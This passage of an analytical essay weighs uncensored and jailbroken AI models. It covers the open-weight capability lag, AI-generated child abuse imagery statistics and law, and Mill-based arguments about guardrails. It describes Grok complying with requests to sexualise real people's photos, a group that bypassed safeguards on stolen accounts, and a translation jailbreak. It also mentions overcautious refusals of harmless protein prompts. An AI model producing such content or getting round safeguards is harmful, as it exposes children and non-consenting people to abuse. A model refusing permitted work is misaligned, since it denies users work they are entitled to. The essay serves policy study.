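Filtering seems most useful against complex harms such as weapons development, and less useful against simple ones such as offensive text. It is unlikely to prevent fraud, since a model that can write an ordinary business email can also write a phishing email. It can also make models less useful, because knowledge that helps hackers, such as coding, also helps programmers. But filtering out knowledge of biological weapons would still let a novelist write murder scenes, so it interferes much less with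 lawful private use than a general tendency to refuse does.

These measures depend on developers choosing to use them, and some open-weight models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Someone who wants help with such tasks would not need Heretic or a Dolphin model.

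### How far behind are open-weight models?

Pliny expects malicious users to switch to open-weight models. How much they would lose by switching depends partly on how far those models lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap in general capability averaged four months from January to May 2026.

The gap in cyber skills seems to be similar or slightly wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a February version of Claude on 70 short tasks. The Decoder also covered a Lyptus Research study that put the gap in offensive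 cyber skills at about 5.7 months.

These estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, but most of the models that hobbyists alter are much smaller. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent had between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. An offender using one of these at home is probably well over six months behind the best closed models. For those who can pay, renting powerful computers may bring the lag close to the published estimates.

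Even a short lag can help defenders. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix holes in their software may stay ahead of attackers who use open ones. Guardrails on a new closed model can therefore protect people for some months, even if a comparable open-weight model follows. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which AISI says creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also recognises the benefits of these models, which people can run without sending their data to a company, adapt to their needs, and keep using after the developer has changed its mind.

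## How are uncensored models used to make sexual abuse imagery?

Offenders now make some child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with open-weight image models, which generate pictures from a written description or an existing picture. CSAM means images or videos that show the sexual abuse of a child. Unlike a phishing email, it can do harm without being sent to anyone. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or share it, whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

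"Uncensored" means something slightly different for image models. An abliterated text model is still general-purpose, but offenders who want CSAM often go further and train an image model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, which makes it a tool specifically for producing CSAM.

Sexual images of adults need separate treatment from those of children. Adults can agree to appear in such images, and a picture of an invented adult exposes nobody. The wrong is faking a real person without their consent. Children cannot consent, and British law also bans abuse images of children who do not exist. The two problems overlap in "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude and will often do so for children as well as adults.

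### How many images are there?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for CSAM and gets it taken down. It has legal permission to view the material, which most researchers lack, so few outsiders can check its figures.

In its first review, in 2023, the IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month and selected 11,108 for assessment, according to the World Childhood Foundation. Neither figure is a count of criminal images. NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* reports that a second 30-day review, in spring 2024, found 3,512 AI-generated CSAM images and videos. That was 17 per cent more than in autumn 2023, which implies that the first review confirmed about 3,000.

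The later figures cover everything the IWF's analysts dealt with, not just one forum. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, up 14 per cent on 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of these, 4,586 were still images, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and 3,443 were videos. The number of videos was up from 13 in 2024, an increase of 26,385 per cent according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

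That percentage is correct, but it is calculated from a very small starting number. The 14 per cent rise implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, nearly all of it still images. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost nothing to more than two-fifths of the total.

The trend also depends on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. One report can contain many images, so the same year can show a rise of 14 per cent when images are counted and 154 per cent when reports are. The Japan Times counts web pages, which rose from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025.

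In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512, the second slightly lower than the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. 2025 was a low year for still images, so the comparison exaggerates the long-term rise. Even so, analysts were finding images about 80 per cent faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2024.

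| Period | What the IWF counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | AI images posted to one forum, criminal or not | 20,254 | World Childhood Foundation |
| 30 days in spring 2024 | AI-generated CSAM images and videos on a dark web forum | 3,512 | NBC News |
| 2024 | Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | The Independent |
| 2024 | AI-generated CSAM videos | 13 | IWF |
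| 2025 | Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 491 | The Independent |
| 2025 | Realistic AI-generated CSAM, still images | 4,586 | IWF |
| 2025 | AI-generated CSAM videos | 3,443 | IWF |
| First half of 2026 | AI-generated CSAM, still images | 6,310 | Pandey |

All these numbers probably understate how much AI-generated abuse imagery exists. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file indicates this, so they may count a convincing fake as an ordinary photograph. They also cannot see what offenders keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted messages. The totals do not show how many children or offenders are involved, because one person can generate many images of the same child.

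Most CSAM still comes from cameras. AI-generated images were about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. They accounted for 491 of the 311,610 confirmed reports in the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, or less than 0.2 per cent.

The IWF also concludes that offenders use AI to make more extreme material. This is clearly true of videos, since 65 per cent of AI-generated videos were in the most serious legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. The pattern for still images is mixed. AI-generated images were more likely than others to be in the most serious category (23 per cent against 15), but also more likely to be in the least serious (64 per cent against 50).

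### Whom the images harm

Survivors of past abuse have the most at stake. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted. Photographs of the abuse still circulate. Offenders have trained models on them and given the models away, so strangers can now generate new images of her being abused. Sometimes analysts can tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the scene never took place.

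The effect of synthetic images on offending is unsettled. Some people argue that a wholly invented image has no victim and might even keep an offender away from real children. The IWF replies that there is no evidence for this, and that viewing such material makes abuse more likely. It cites a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44 per cent of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37 per cent said they had sought it. But the survey was about CSAM in general, relied on what respondents chose to disclose, and can't show whether viewing led to contact or whether people already inclined to seek contact also viewed more. Whatever the effect on offending, many of the models that make synthetic images depend on photographs of real children.

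Nudify services have a different group of victims, and often a different group of offenders. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through Telegram groups organised around more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers. In a British survey, 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Few of these children would know how to alter a model, which nudify services don't require them to do.

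Fake nude images can humiliate the person they depict as much as real ones. One girl, who was 14 when classmates made such images of her, told an American newspaper that she felt the same shame and guilt as she would have over a real photograph. The Children's Commissioner for England reported that some girls were posting less online as a precaution, and compared this to not walking home alone at night.

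Criminals also use the images for blackmail. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that an extortionist no longer needs a genuine nude picture, because an ordinary photograph from social media is enough. British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have come from ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the IWF had acted on 268 reports of confirmed CSAM that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a British child safeguarding board.

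Fewer organisations count fake sexual images of adults, so the number of these images is much less certain. Hughes and colleagues advise against panic over AI and cybercrime, but they consider AI-assisted harassment, particularly of women, a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking.

Realistic fakes also make it harder to rescue children, because police who find abuse images need to know whether a child is in danger now. They may spend weeks looking for someone who does not exist, or stop looking for a child who needs help because they mistake a photograph for a synthetic image. Defendants could also claim that genuine evidence came from an AI model, although the IWF says such arguments are still uncommon in these cases.

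### Models that offenders adapt themselves

Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University examined how abuse communities talked about AI in 2023. They searched a collection of dark web forum posts for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", then read a sample of the 19,951 results, nearly half of which were links. *AI-produced child sexual abuse material* (Davy, 2024) reports that the people making images were not AI experts. They taught themselves from guides that other members shared, asked more experienced members for help, and encouraged others to start. They also asked for existing CSAM to practise on, so synthetic images were adding to the demand for photographs of real abuse.

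Hughes and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that these communities retrain models to get the images they want and to get round the developers' built-in restrictions. The study does not show how common this is, because everyone in it already belonged to a forum about child sexual exploitation. Davy's view that such offending is "heading towards the mainstream" was more a prediction than a finding.

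Later discoveries show that offenders share these models. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum, including some that generated likenesses of identified victims, child actors and young athletes. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The IWF also found subscription sites on the ordinary web that let customers generate images from a choice of children.

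The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making CSAM, because they work offline and no company can see what the user does. Members of some dark web forums warn each other not to use hosted services such as Grok, for fear that the company could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries. Monitoring deters these offenders even when the hosted model itself refuses little. The evidence for this is only what they tell each other, and anyone who does use a hosted service has reason to keep quiet about it, but their behaviour fits what they say.

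Pliny's claim that malicious users would move to open models is therefore largely right about this group. But it doesn't follow that guardrails mainly hinder honest people, as Pliny inferred, because guardrails keep committed offenders away from the most capable image models, which the IWF says are several months ahead of the open ones.

### Stolen access to a guarded service

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved models that stayed on the providers' own computers. According to Microsoft, members of the group used customers' login details found online to get into paid accounts for AI services, including Microsoft's. They then bypassed the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making prohibited images. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

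Microsoft sued in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and obtained an order to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft made these allegations in a civil case, and the criminal courts have not tested them.

Storm-2139's business resembled that of Xanthorox and other wrappers, except that it used stolen accounts. Like them, it depended on a company that could cut it off. But a company's control over a guarded service does not by itself make the service safe, and Storm-2139's customers still got their images before Microsoft stopped them.

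### Grok in early 2026

Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X were asking the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and it often complied. They did not need stolen credentials or a model of their own. Hughes and colleagues write that xAI had promoted the image generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. It was also built into a network that millions of people already used, and anyone could use it without training. The scandal led to calls to ban X, and xAI tightened the restrictions in January.

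The IWF cites a news report of a study that estimated the total at about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The figure includes images of both adults and children, and many sexualised images are not illegal. The IWF's own evidence is much narrower. In January an offender posted 16 images to a dark web forum and claimed to have made them with Grok. Three were criminal under British law, in the least serious category, and the IWF considered another eight exploitative. It could not verify that Grok had made the 16 images.

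Even if the estimate of three million is several times too high, it suggests that a great many people will make such pictures when a familiar product lets them. Most of these people had probably never trained a model or visited a criminal forum. Adapted open models are therefore most dangerous to children whom committed offenders target, while weak restrictions on a popular service endanger almost anyone who has a photograph online.

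### What a dollar a picture suggests

The forum seller who charged $1 for a fake nude in 2023 asked about 80 cents a picture for larger orders and claimed to have created the AI with three partners. Hughes and colleagues take the advertisement as a sign that guardrails were stopping some people. They suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work.

The price is a rough measure at best. It leaves out the trouble of finding the forum, trusting a criminal and handing over a photograph, and it depends on computing costs, competition and demand. A lower price might only mean that more sellers had arrived. The advertisement also doesn't show that anyone bought a picture.

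By the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho were describing nudify services as free or very cheap. The rush to use Grok suggests that a mainstream product's refusal still made a difference, even with those alternatives available. Having to make a small effort, or to seek out a service that exists only for this purpose, seems to put off many people who would use a tool already in front of them.

### The law in late 2026

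British law already covered the images. A 1978 law applies to realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse material as it does to photographs, and a 2009 law makes it an offence to possess cartoons and other unrealistic images of child abuse. Neither law made it illegal to have a model adapted to produce such images.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, is meant to close that gap. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", defined as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," CSA images. A generator can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. A person has a defence if they did not know or suspect what they had. A company that unknowingly hosts such a model commits no offence if it removes the model promptly once it finds out.

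The offence, as worded, depends on what the tool is for. According to the government's factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. On that reading, someone who publishes a general uncensored model does not commit this offence, even if a stranger later adapts it to make CSAM. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing.

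Parliament has passed the offence, but it may not yet apply. In August 2026, the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, or not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, says that only certain provisions began on 29 June. A later DWF list of those provisions includes measures on "image generators", but the official text does not confirm that section 72 is one of them.

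In England and Wales, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also bans making or supplying nudification tools and requires platforms to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours.

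US law focuses on images and their publication. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. The Act does not ban nudify apps. Prosecutors can use federal CSAM law when an AI-generated image shows a real child, and obscenity law when the child is invented. However, one district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of images of invented children. According to the IWF, 45 states had their own laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by March 2026, but no federal law specifically covered the tools for making it.

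In March 2026, the law on AI-generated CSAM still varied between EU member states. A proposed directive would criminalise this material throughout the EU, and the European Parliament wanted the directive to cover the models as well. The Council, which represents the national governments, proposed an exemption for personal use, which the IWF regards as a loophole. The EU's AI Act did not expressly ban nudify apps at that time.

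In February 2025, the EU police agency Europol supported Operation Cumberland against a group that distributed CSAM made entirely with AI. Authorities from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Europol said that the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. The IWF was still urging the EU to act in October 2026.

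## Does the case against paternalism hold when other people are harmed?

People who complain that AI companies treat adults like children are relying on part of the classic argument against paternalism, best known from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). That argument makes an exception for people who are harmed without having a say, which would include a child whose photograph a stranger turns into an abuse image and an employee who opens a phishing email.

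### The reason that Mill ruled out

Mill held that society may use power over adults against their will only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may warn, argue with or plead with the person, but they may not use force. Mill applied this rule to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law. He excluded children from the rule because they need protection from their own choices.

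The American philosopher Joel Feinberg stated the two halves of the doctrine more exactly in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected legal paternalism, the view that preventing harm to the person who acts is always a good reason for a criminal law. He accepted the harm principle, which holds that preventing harm to other people is always a good reason, provided that the law would work and no alternative would work as well without greater drawbacks. Feinberg noted that nearly all writers accept some version of the harm principle and disagree mainly about whether other reasons count too.

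Anti-paternalism therefore rules out only one reason for restricting people, which is that the restriction is for their own good. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks that Feinberg's case against paternalism fails, but he too holds that restricting one person to protect others who haven't consented is not paternalistic. Even a sound argument against paternalism gives a fraudster no objection to a chatbot's refusal to write a phishing email, because the refusal protects other people.

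"Harm" here has Feinberg's narrow meaning, in which an act harms someone only if it sets back their interests and violates their rights. People who consent to a risk can't complain of harm in this sense, and neither can people who merely dislike what others do in private. Two adults who use a chatbot to write explicit messages to each other harm nobody, even if the idea disgusts their neighbours.

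Mill also warned that harm to others does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination causes loss to everyone who fails it, and society rightly allows this. A refusal that protects other people meets Mill's minimum condition for interference, but it could still be too broad or achieve too little.

Even opponents of paternalism allow some interference for a person's own good. Mill thought that a passer-by may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg similarly accepted what he called soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not really voluntary. He wanted stricter standards of voluntariness where the harm is grave or irreversible. On that view, OpenAI's rule against describing suicide methods may be defensible even to an anti-paternalist,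 since a chatbot can't reliably tell a settled decision from one made in a crisis.

In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024), the MIT philosopher Kevin Mills applies this kind of reasoning to technology companies. He argues that developers should restrict what their products can do only to prevent accidental misuse or to stop people from using the technology to violate others' rights, so long as the restriction is proportionate. He accepts that some deliberate misuse will follow, but thinks liberty is worth it. By his test, developers shouldn't make a model refuse to write a love scene to protect the user from himself, but they may make it refuse to write a phishing email if this doesn't burden honest users too much.

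### How many forbidden requests put only the user at risk?

Researchers measure jailbreaks with benchmarks, which are standard sets of requests that models are supposed to refuse. These can be used to judge roughly how far the case against paternalism applies. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful behaviours for *HarmBench*, 400 of them text-only. They took their categories partly from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and chose behaviours that "most reasonable people" would not want a public model to exhibit.

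One hundred of the text behaviours concern copyright. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested a Mistral model on the other 300 and gives the number in each remaining category. The table sorts the categories by who mainly bears the risk. The sorting is a judgement about whole categories, and the last column gives the main exceptions.

| HarmBench category | Text behaviours | Main group | Exceptions within it |
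|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 | Harm to third parties | Copies that cost the author nothing |
| Cybercrime and intrusion | 67 | Harm to third parties | Tests on one's own systems |
| Illegal activities | 65 | Harm to third parties | Suicide, if users ask for themselves |
| Misinformation | 65 | Contested expression | Defamation, which has a victim |
| Chemical and biological weapons, and drugs | 56 | Harm to third parties | Drugs for the user's own use |
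| Harassment and bullying | 25 | Harm to third parties | Hate speech that stays private |
| General harm | 22 | Risk to the user alone | Privacy violations |

On this sorting, about 78 per cent of the behaviours threaten third parties, 16 per cent are contested expression, and between 5 and 6 per cent put only the user at risk. Some people would not count copying song lyrics as a serious harm. Without the copyright behaviours, the shares are 71, 22 and 7 per cent.

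A more generous sorting wouldn't change the result much. Even if every item about chemical and biological weapons and drugs concerned a drug for the user's own use, which is plainly untrue, the user-only share would be only about 20 per cent of the 400 items.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a second benchmark, with 313 prompts in six categories. None of the six is mainly about risk to the user. Drug use, suicide and self-harm appear only as items within the categories for illegal goods and violence. Even the "sexual content" category covers things like extortion, stalking and the distribution of illicit material, so a love scene between two fictional adults would not belong in it.

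Two of the StrongREJECT categories, disinformation and hate, mostly cover contested expression, although both also include acts with clear victims, such as cyberbullying. Each category has at least 50 prompts, so these two together contain 100 to 113, about a third of the total. The other two-thirds are in categories that mostly concern harm to third parties. Researchers still use parts of this benchmark. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) reproduces its scoring instructions.

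These shares don't show how often real users meet a paternalistic refusal. Souly and colleagues included only behaviour that every usage policy they consulted forbids. They removed existing prompts about politics and lobbying because models almost always answered them, and dropped any other prompt that even one of nine leading models would answer. This left the refusals that companies find easiest to defend. The refusals that frustrate a novelist day to day are largely missing, and a survey of ordinary users might find paternalistic refusals much more common.

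The benchmarks are a better guide to what a general jailbreak or an uncensored model makes available, since either one gives access to everything the benchmarks list. Anti-paternalism can justify only the small part of that list where users put only themselves at risk.

### Contested expression needs a different argument

Defenders of jailbreaking can't use anti-paternalism to extend their case to the contested third or so of StrongREJECT. In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, the legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024) points out that anti-paternalism does little to settle disputes about speech, because authorities almost never punish speakers to protect them from themselves and are nearly always worried about someone else.

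Mill had a separate principle for this, absolute freedom of "thought and discussion". He believed that societies flourish when public opinion can correct its own errors, which requires that people be free to express opinions others consider false. Blasi reads the principle as strong but limited to opinions offered as a contribution to discussion, with weaker protection for other kinds of communication. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not deliver it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

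One HarmBench item includes a profile of a voter called Sarah Johnson, with her hobbies and favourite causes, and a request for a personalised email to persuade her that Republicans had been stuffing ballot boxes. Mill would probably count an essay arguing that an election was rigged as discussion, even if the essay were wrong. The email is much harder to defend as discussion, because the sender is using Sarah's profile to find what will persuade her and need not believe the claim.

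Whether the text wrongs anyone also depends on where it goes. On Feinberg's account, a racist joke that never leaves a private chat wrongs nobody, though many people would object to it. If the user sends one to the same colleague every morning, that is harassment. The chatbot gets the same request in both cases, so a company that refuses it will sometimes protect a victim and sometimes interfere with a private bad habit.

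### Mill on selling poison

Hartford compares an uncensored model to a knife. Mill considered a closely similar case in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he asked how far the state may restrict the sale of poisons, which can be used for murder but also have innocent and useful purposes.

Mill argued that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, it would be right to ban them. An image model trained on photographs of a particular child to produce abuse images is very close to this case, and it would be absurd to call it a neutral tool. A general uncensored model is different because people can use it to write either horror stories or scam messages.

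Mill rejected a ban on poisons with honest uses. He also rejected a rule requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because it would make the poison expensive for legitimate buyers and sometimes impossible to get. But he accepted a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He suggested that sellers keep a register of the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness.

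The register would barely inconvenience an honest buyer but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection. Mill called this "preappointed evidence", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It is consistent with Hartford's view that users are responsible for what they do, because it helps the authorities hold them responsible. But the way he distributes his models is at odds with this approach, because anyone can download them without leaving a useful record.

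Hosted chatbots already have something like Mill's register in their accounts and logs. These are far more intrusive than a chemist's record of who bought arsenic and when, because they may contain a person's medical worries, political doubts and unfinished novel. Mill could reasonably say that his register placed almost no burden on honest buyers, but a company that stores every conversation can't say that about its users.

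The comparison is also weak for downloaded models. A bottle of poison runs out, and the register identifies the person who bought it. A model file can pass from one stranger to another indefinitely, so a record of the first download soon becomes useless. Anyone who wants to apply Mill's solution to open-weight models has to find another way to trace misuse, or else choose between restricting the release and tolerating the harm.

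The neutral-tool argument also assumes that only one person can be responsible for a harm. Mill thought that offering goods to the public affects other people, so society may take an interest in it. A murderer's guilt doesn't settle how careful the chemist who sold the poison should have been. Similarly, a fraudster can be fully to blame for a fraud while the person who published the model is still answerable for releasing it carelessly.

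### Encryption and Tornado Cash

Encryption is a stronger precedent for defenders of uncensored models. It scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and it protects drug dealers as well as it protects anyone else. Many democracies still allow strong encryption, partly because weakening it would expose honest people, since a secret way in for the police could also let in thieves and hostile governments. Restricting encryption would therefore protect some third parties but put others at risk.

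Uncensored models share encryption's advantage only where they help protect people. A security team that uses one to find holes in a hospital's software has a good case for access. A horror writer also has a legitimate interest in using one, but nobody becomes less safe if the writer has to wait for access. The comparison with encryption therefore supports access for defenders much more clearly than release to everyone.

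Tornado Cash is a closer match in some ways, because governments did act against it. It is a mixer, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily connect a deposit with a withdrawal. Honest users may want this because their payments are otherwise public. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because criminals were using it to launder money. *Schrödinger's AI*, a Substack essay, compares this to how some governments are starting to treat AI models. According to the essay, the Treasury judged Tornado Cash by what it did in practice, without asking whether it had legitimate uses.

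The essay also argues that "jailbreak" is a misnomer because the user alters nothing and only finds an input the model will respond to, so the system has in a sense permitted the result. A reader replied in the comments that being able to pick the lock on somebody's house doesn't entitle anyone to go in. The reader is right, at least about permission. Sending a phishing email isn't acceptable just because a model will produce it.

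In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that programs nobody could own, change or switch off were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

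Defenders of uncensored models should be careful about citing this as a victory. The court interpreted a statute and did not decide that tools are morally neutral or that their makers bear no responsibility. The case does suggest that the law has more difficulty with software that nobody controls, like a copied Dolphin file, than with a service that somebody runs, like the Xanthorox wrapper. That difference affects whom a government can stop, but not whether it was right to release the file.

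### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to judge a release that helps some people and harms others is to compare the total benefit with the total harm. Suppose someone publishes an uncensored model. Let *m* be the share of its users who misuse it, and *c* the share of those misusers who could not have committed the offence without it. Let *h* be the harm that each of these newly capable offenders does, and *b* the benefit to each legitimate user, in the same units.

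For each user on average, the release then produces a benefit of (1 − *m*)*b* and causes additional harm of *mch*. The two are equal when

*m* = *b* / (*b* + *ch*).

If the share of misusers is lower than this, the release does more good than harm. The table shows this threshold for three sets of invented numbers, with the benefit to a legitimate user set at 1. The last column shows the threshold if the harm must be five times the benefit before anyone may object, a variation discussed below.

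| Invented case | *c* | *h* | Break-even share of misusers | Share at which harm is five times benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm, easy to do without the model | 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 83% |
| Larger harm, some uplift | 0.1 | 1,000 | About 1% | About 5% |
| Grave harm, considerable uplift | 0.5 | 10,000 | About 0.02% | About 0.1% |

In the middle case, if a model had 100,000 users, about 990 misusers would be enough to cancel out the benefit to everyone else. Only 99 of them would be newly capable, but those 99 would do 99,000 units of harm. In the last case, only about 20 misusers would be enough, ten of them newly capable.

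If *c* is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100 per cent, so no amount of misuse would count against the release. The claim that criminals would manage perfectly well without these models assumes that *c* is zero. That was roughly right for hacking by beginners in 2023 and 2024. It is much less plausible for fake nude pictures, because most offenders could not have made a convincing image themselves. If a model can help with both, using a single value of *c* will mislead.

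The benchmarks illustrate the same problem. Souly and colleagues chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do little harm. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included some requests that are hard to satisfy with a search engine, such as comparing several published ways of making a drug and picking the easiest to carry out at home undetected. Both benchmarks would class both kinds of request as threats to third parties, but answers to the second kind would help an offender much more.

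Jailbreaks can also reduce *h* by making the model less capable. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's refusals tend to have this effect. When they repeated a well-known attack that translated a request for bomb-making instructions into Scots Gaelic, GPT-4's response listed gathering materials, building the device and testing it, without any useful detail. In 2024 they judged that jailbreaks had so far caused companies only minor embarrassment. That judgement is now out of date, given Microsoft's allegations against Storm-2139 and the espionage campaign that used Claude.

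Nobody knows *m* for any uncensored model, and when *ch* is large, a tenfold error in any of the numbers moves the threshold about tenfold. The calculation can't settle whether to release a particular model, but it shows that the size of the harm and the uplift matter as much as the proportion of honest users. "Almost everyone uses it responsibly" is therefore a poor defence of something that can do grave harm.

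The formula also leaves out offenders who could have committed their crimes without the model but do more damage with it, for example by writing to ten times as many victims. It leaves out people who are better protected because security researchers used the model. And it compares the release only with no release.

That last omission is often the most serious. In the middle case, suppose (again with invented numbers) that refusals aimed only at harm to others would reduce legitimate users' benefit by 5 per cent and prevent half the harm. Adding the refusals would be worthwhile once about 0.1 per cent of users were misusers. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the unrestricted model would do more good than harm but would still be worse than the version with refusals. Feinberg's condition about equally effective alternatives is a reason to look for such options. Anyone can later remove the refusals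 from an open-weight model, though, so the better option may not last.

### Why people who reason from rights reject the sum

The calculation lets small pleasures for thousands of strangers cancel out one person's suffering. In the last invented case, an offender does 10,000 units of harm, perhaps by making abuse images of a child, and the enjoyment of 10,000 people writing stories offsets it. Many philosophers think this reasoning is mistaken. The child has a right against such treatment, and no amount of entertainment for other people justifies overriding it.

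Legitimate users can similarly object that if they have a right to use a tool, they shouldn't lose access to it just because other people's use makes its harms slightly greater than its benefits. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this kind of argument about firearms in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003). He holds that people have a right to own guns and that, although this right can be overridden, a ban would be permissible only if the harms were at least several times greater than the benefits. He also thinks the benefits of private gun ownership are probably greater than the harms.

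If "several" means five, the threshold is higher, as the final column of the table shows, but it is still very low where the harm is grave. Defenders of uncensored models would also have to show that people have a right to them comparable to the right to own guns. Huemer bases that right partly on the value of guns for self-defence, and few people need an unrestricted chatbot to protect their lives.

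A defender could avoid the thresholds by claiming an absolute right. Arneson gives good reasons to doubt that any right is absolute. Every right covers trivial violations as well as serious ones, so a right against theft protects a spare shirt button as well as a house. He argues that insisting on a right would be fanatical when the violation is slight and the consequences of respecting the right are terrible. Refusing to write ransomware for a curious hobbyist restricts the hobbyist's freedom very slightly.

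Appealing to rights doesn't settle the question neatly, because there are rights on both sides. Kevin Mills argues that guardrails must be proportionate, meaning that they must protect other people's rights without restricting users' freedom more than that protection justifies. This test doesn't require adding up minor pleasures, but it still requires a judgement, based on evidence, about how likely and how serious the rights violations are.

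Mill offers little support for absolute rights. He wrote that he would not rely on abstract right and that the final test in ethics was utility, in a broad sense based on people's permanent interests. Blasi thinks Mill applied this test to free discussion as a general rule instead of weighing each opinion separately. A similar approach to AI would look for rules that work well over many cases, such as allowing adult fiction and refusing help with fraud, instead of making a new calculation for every prompt.

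### Restricting everyone because of a few

Defenders of jailbreaking can reply that misuse by some people doesn't justify restricting everyone. Mill similarly objected to limiting the number of pubs to reduce drunkenness, because doing so "exposes all to an inconvenience" on account of those who would drink too much. That passage is about people who harm themselves, so it doesn't transfer directly to fraud. But in discussing poisons, Mill also argued that governments are far more likely to abuse a power to prevent crime than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some offence easier.

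This is a serious objection to vague appeals to safety. It requires whoever imposes a restriction to say which harm it prevents and what honest people lose. A chatbot's refusal to produce a working copy of a bank's login page is easy to justify, because a novelist loses almost nothing by it. The refusals of harmless protein design prompts in *RefusalBench* fail this test, and a company can't defend them by mentioning bioweapons.

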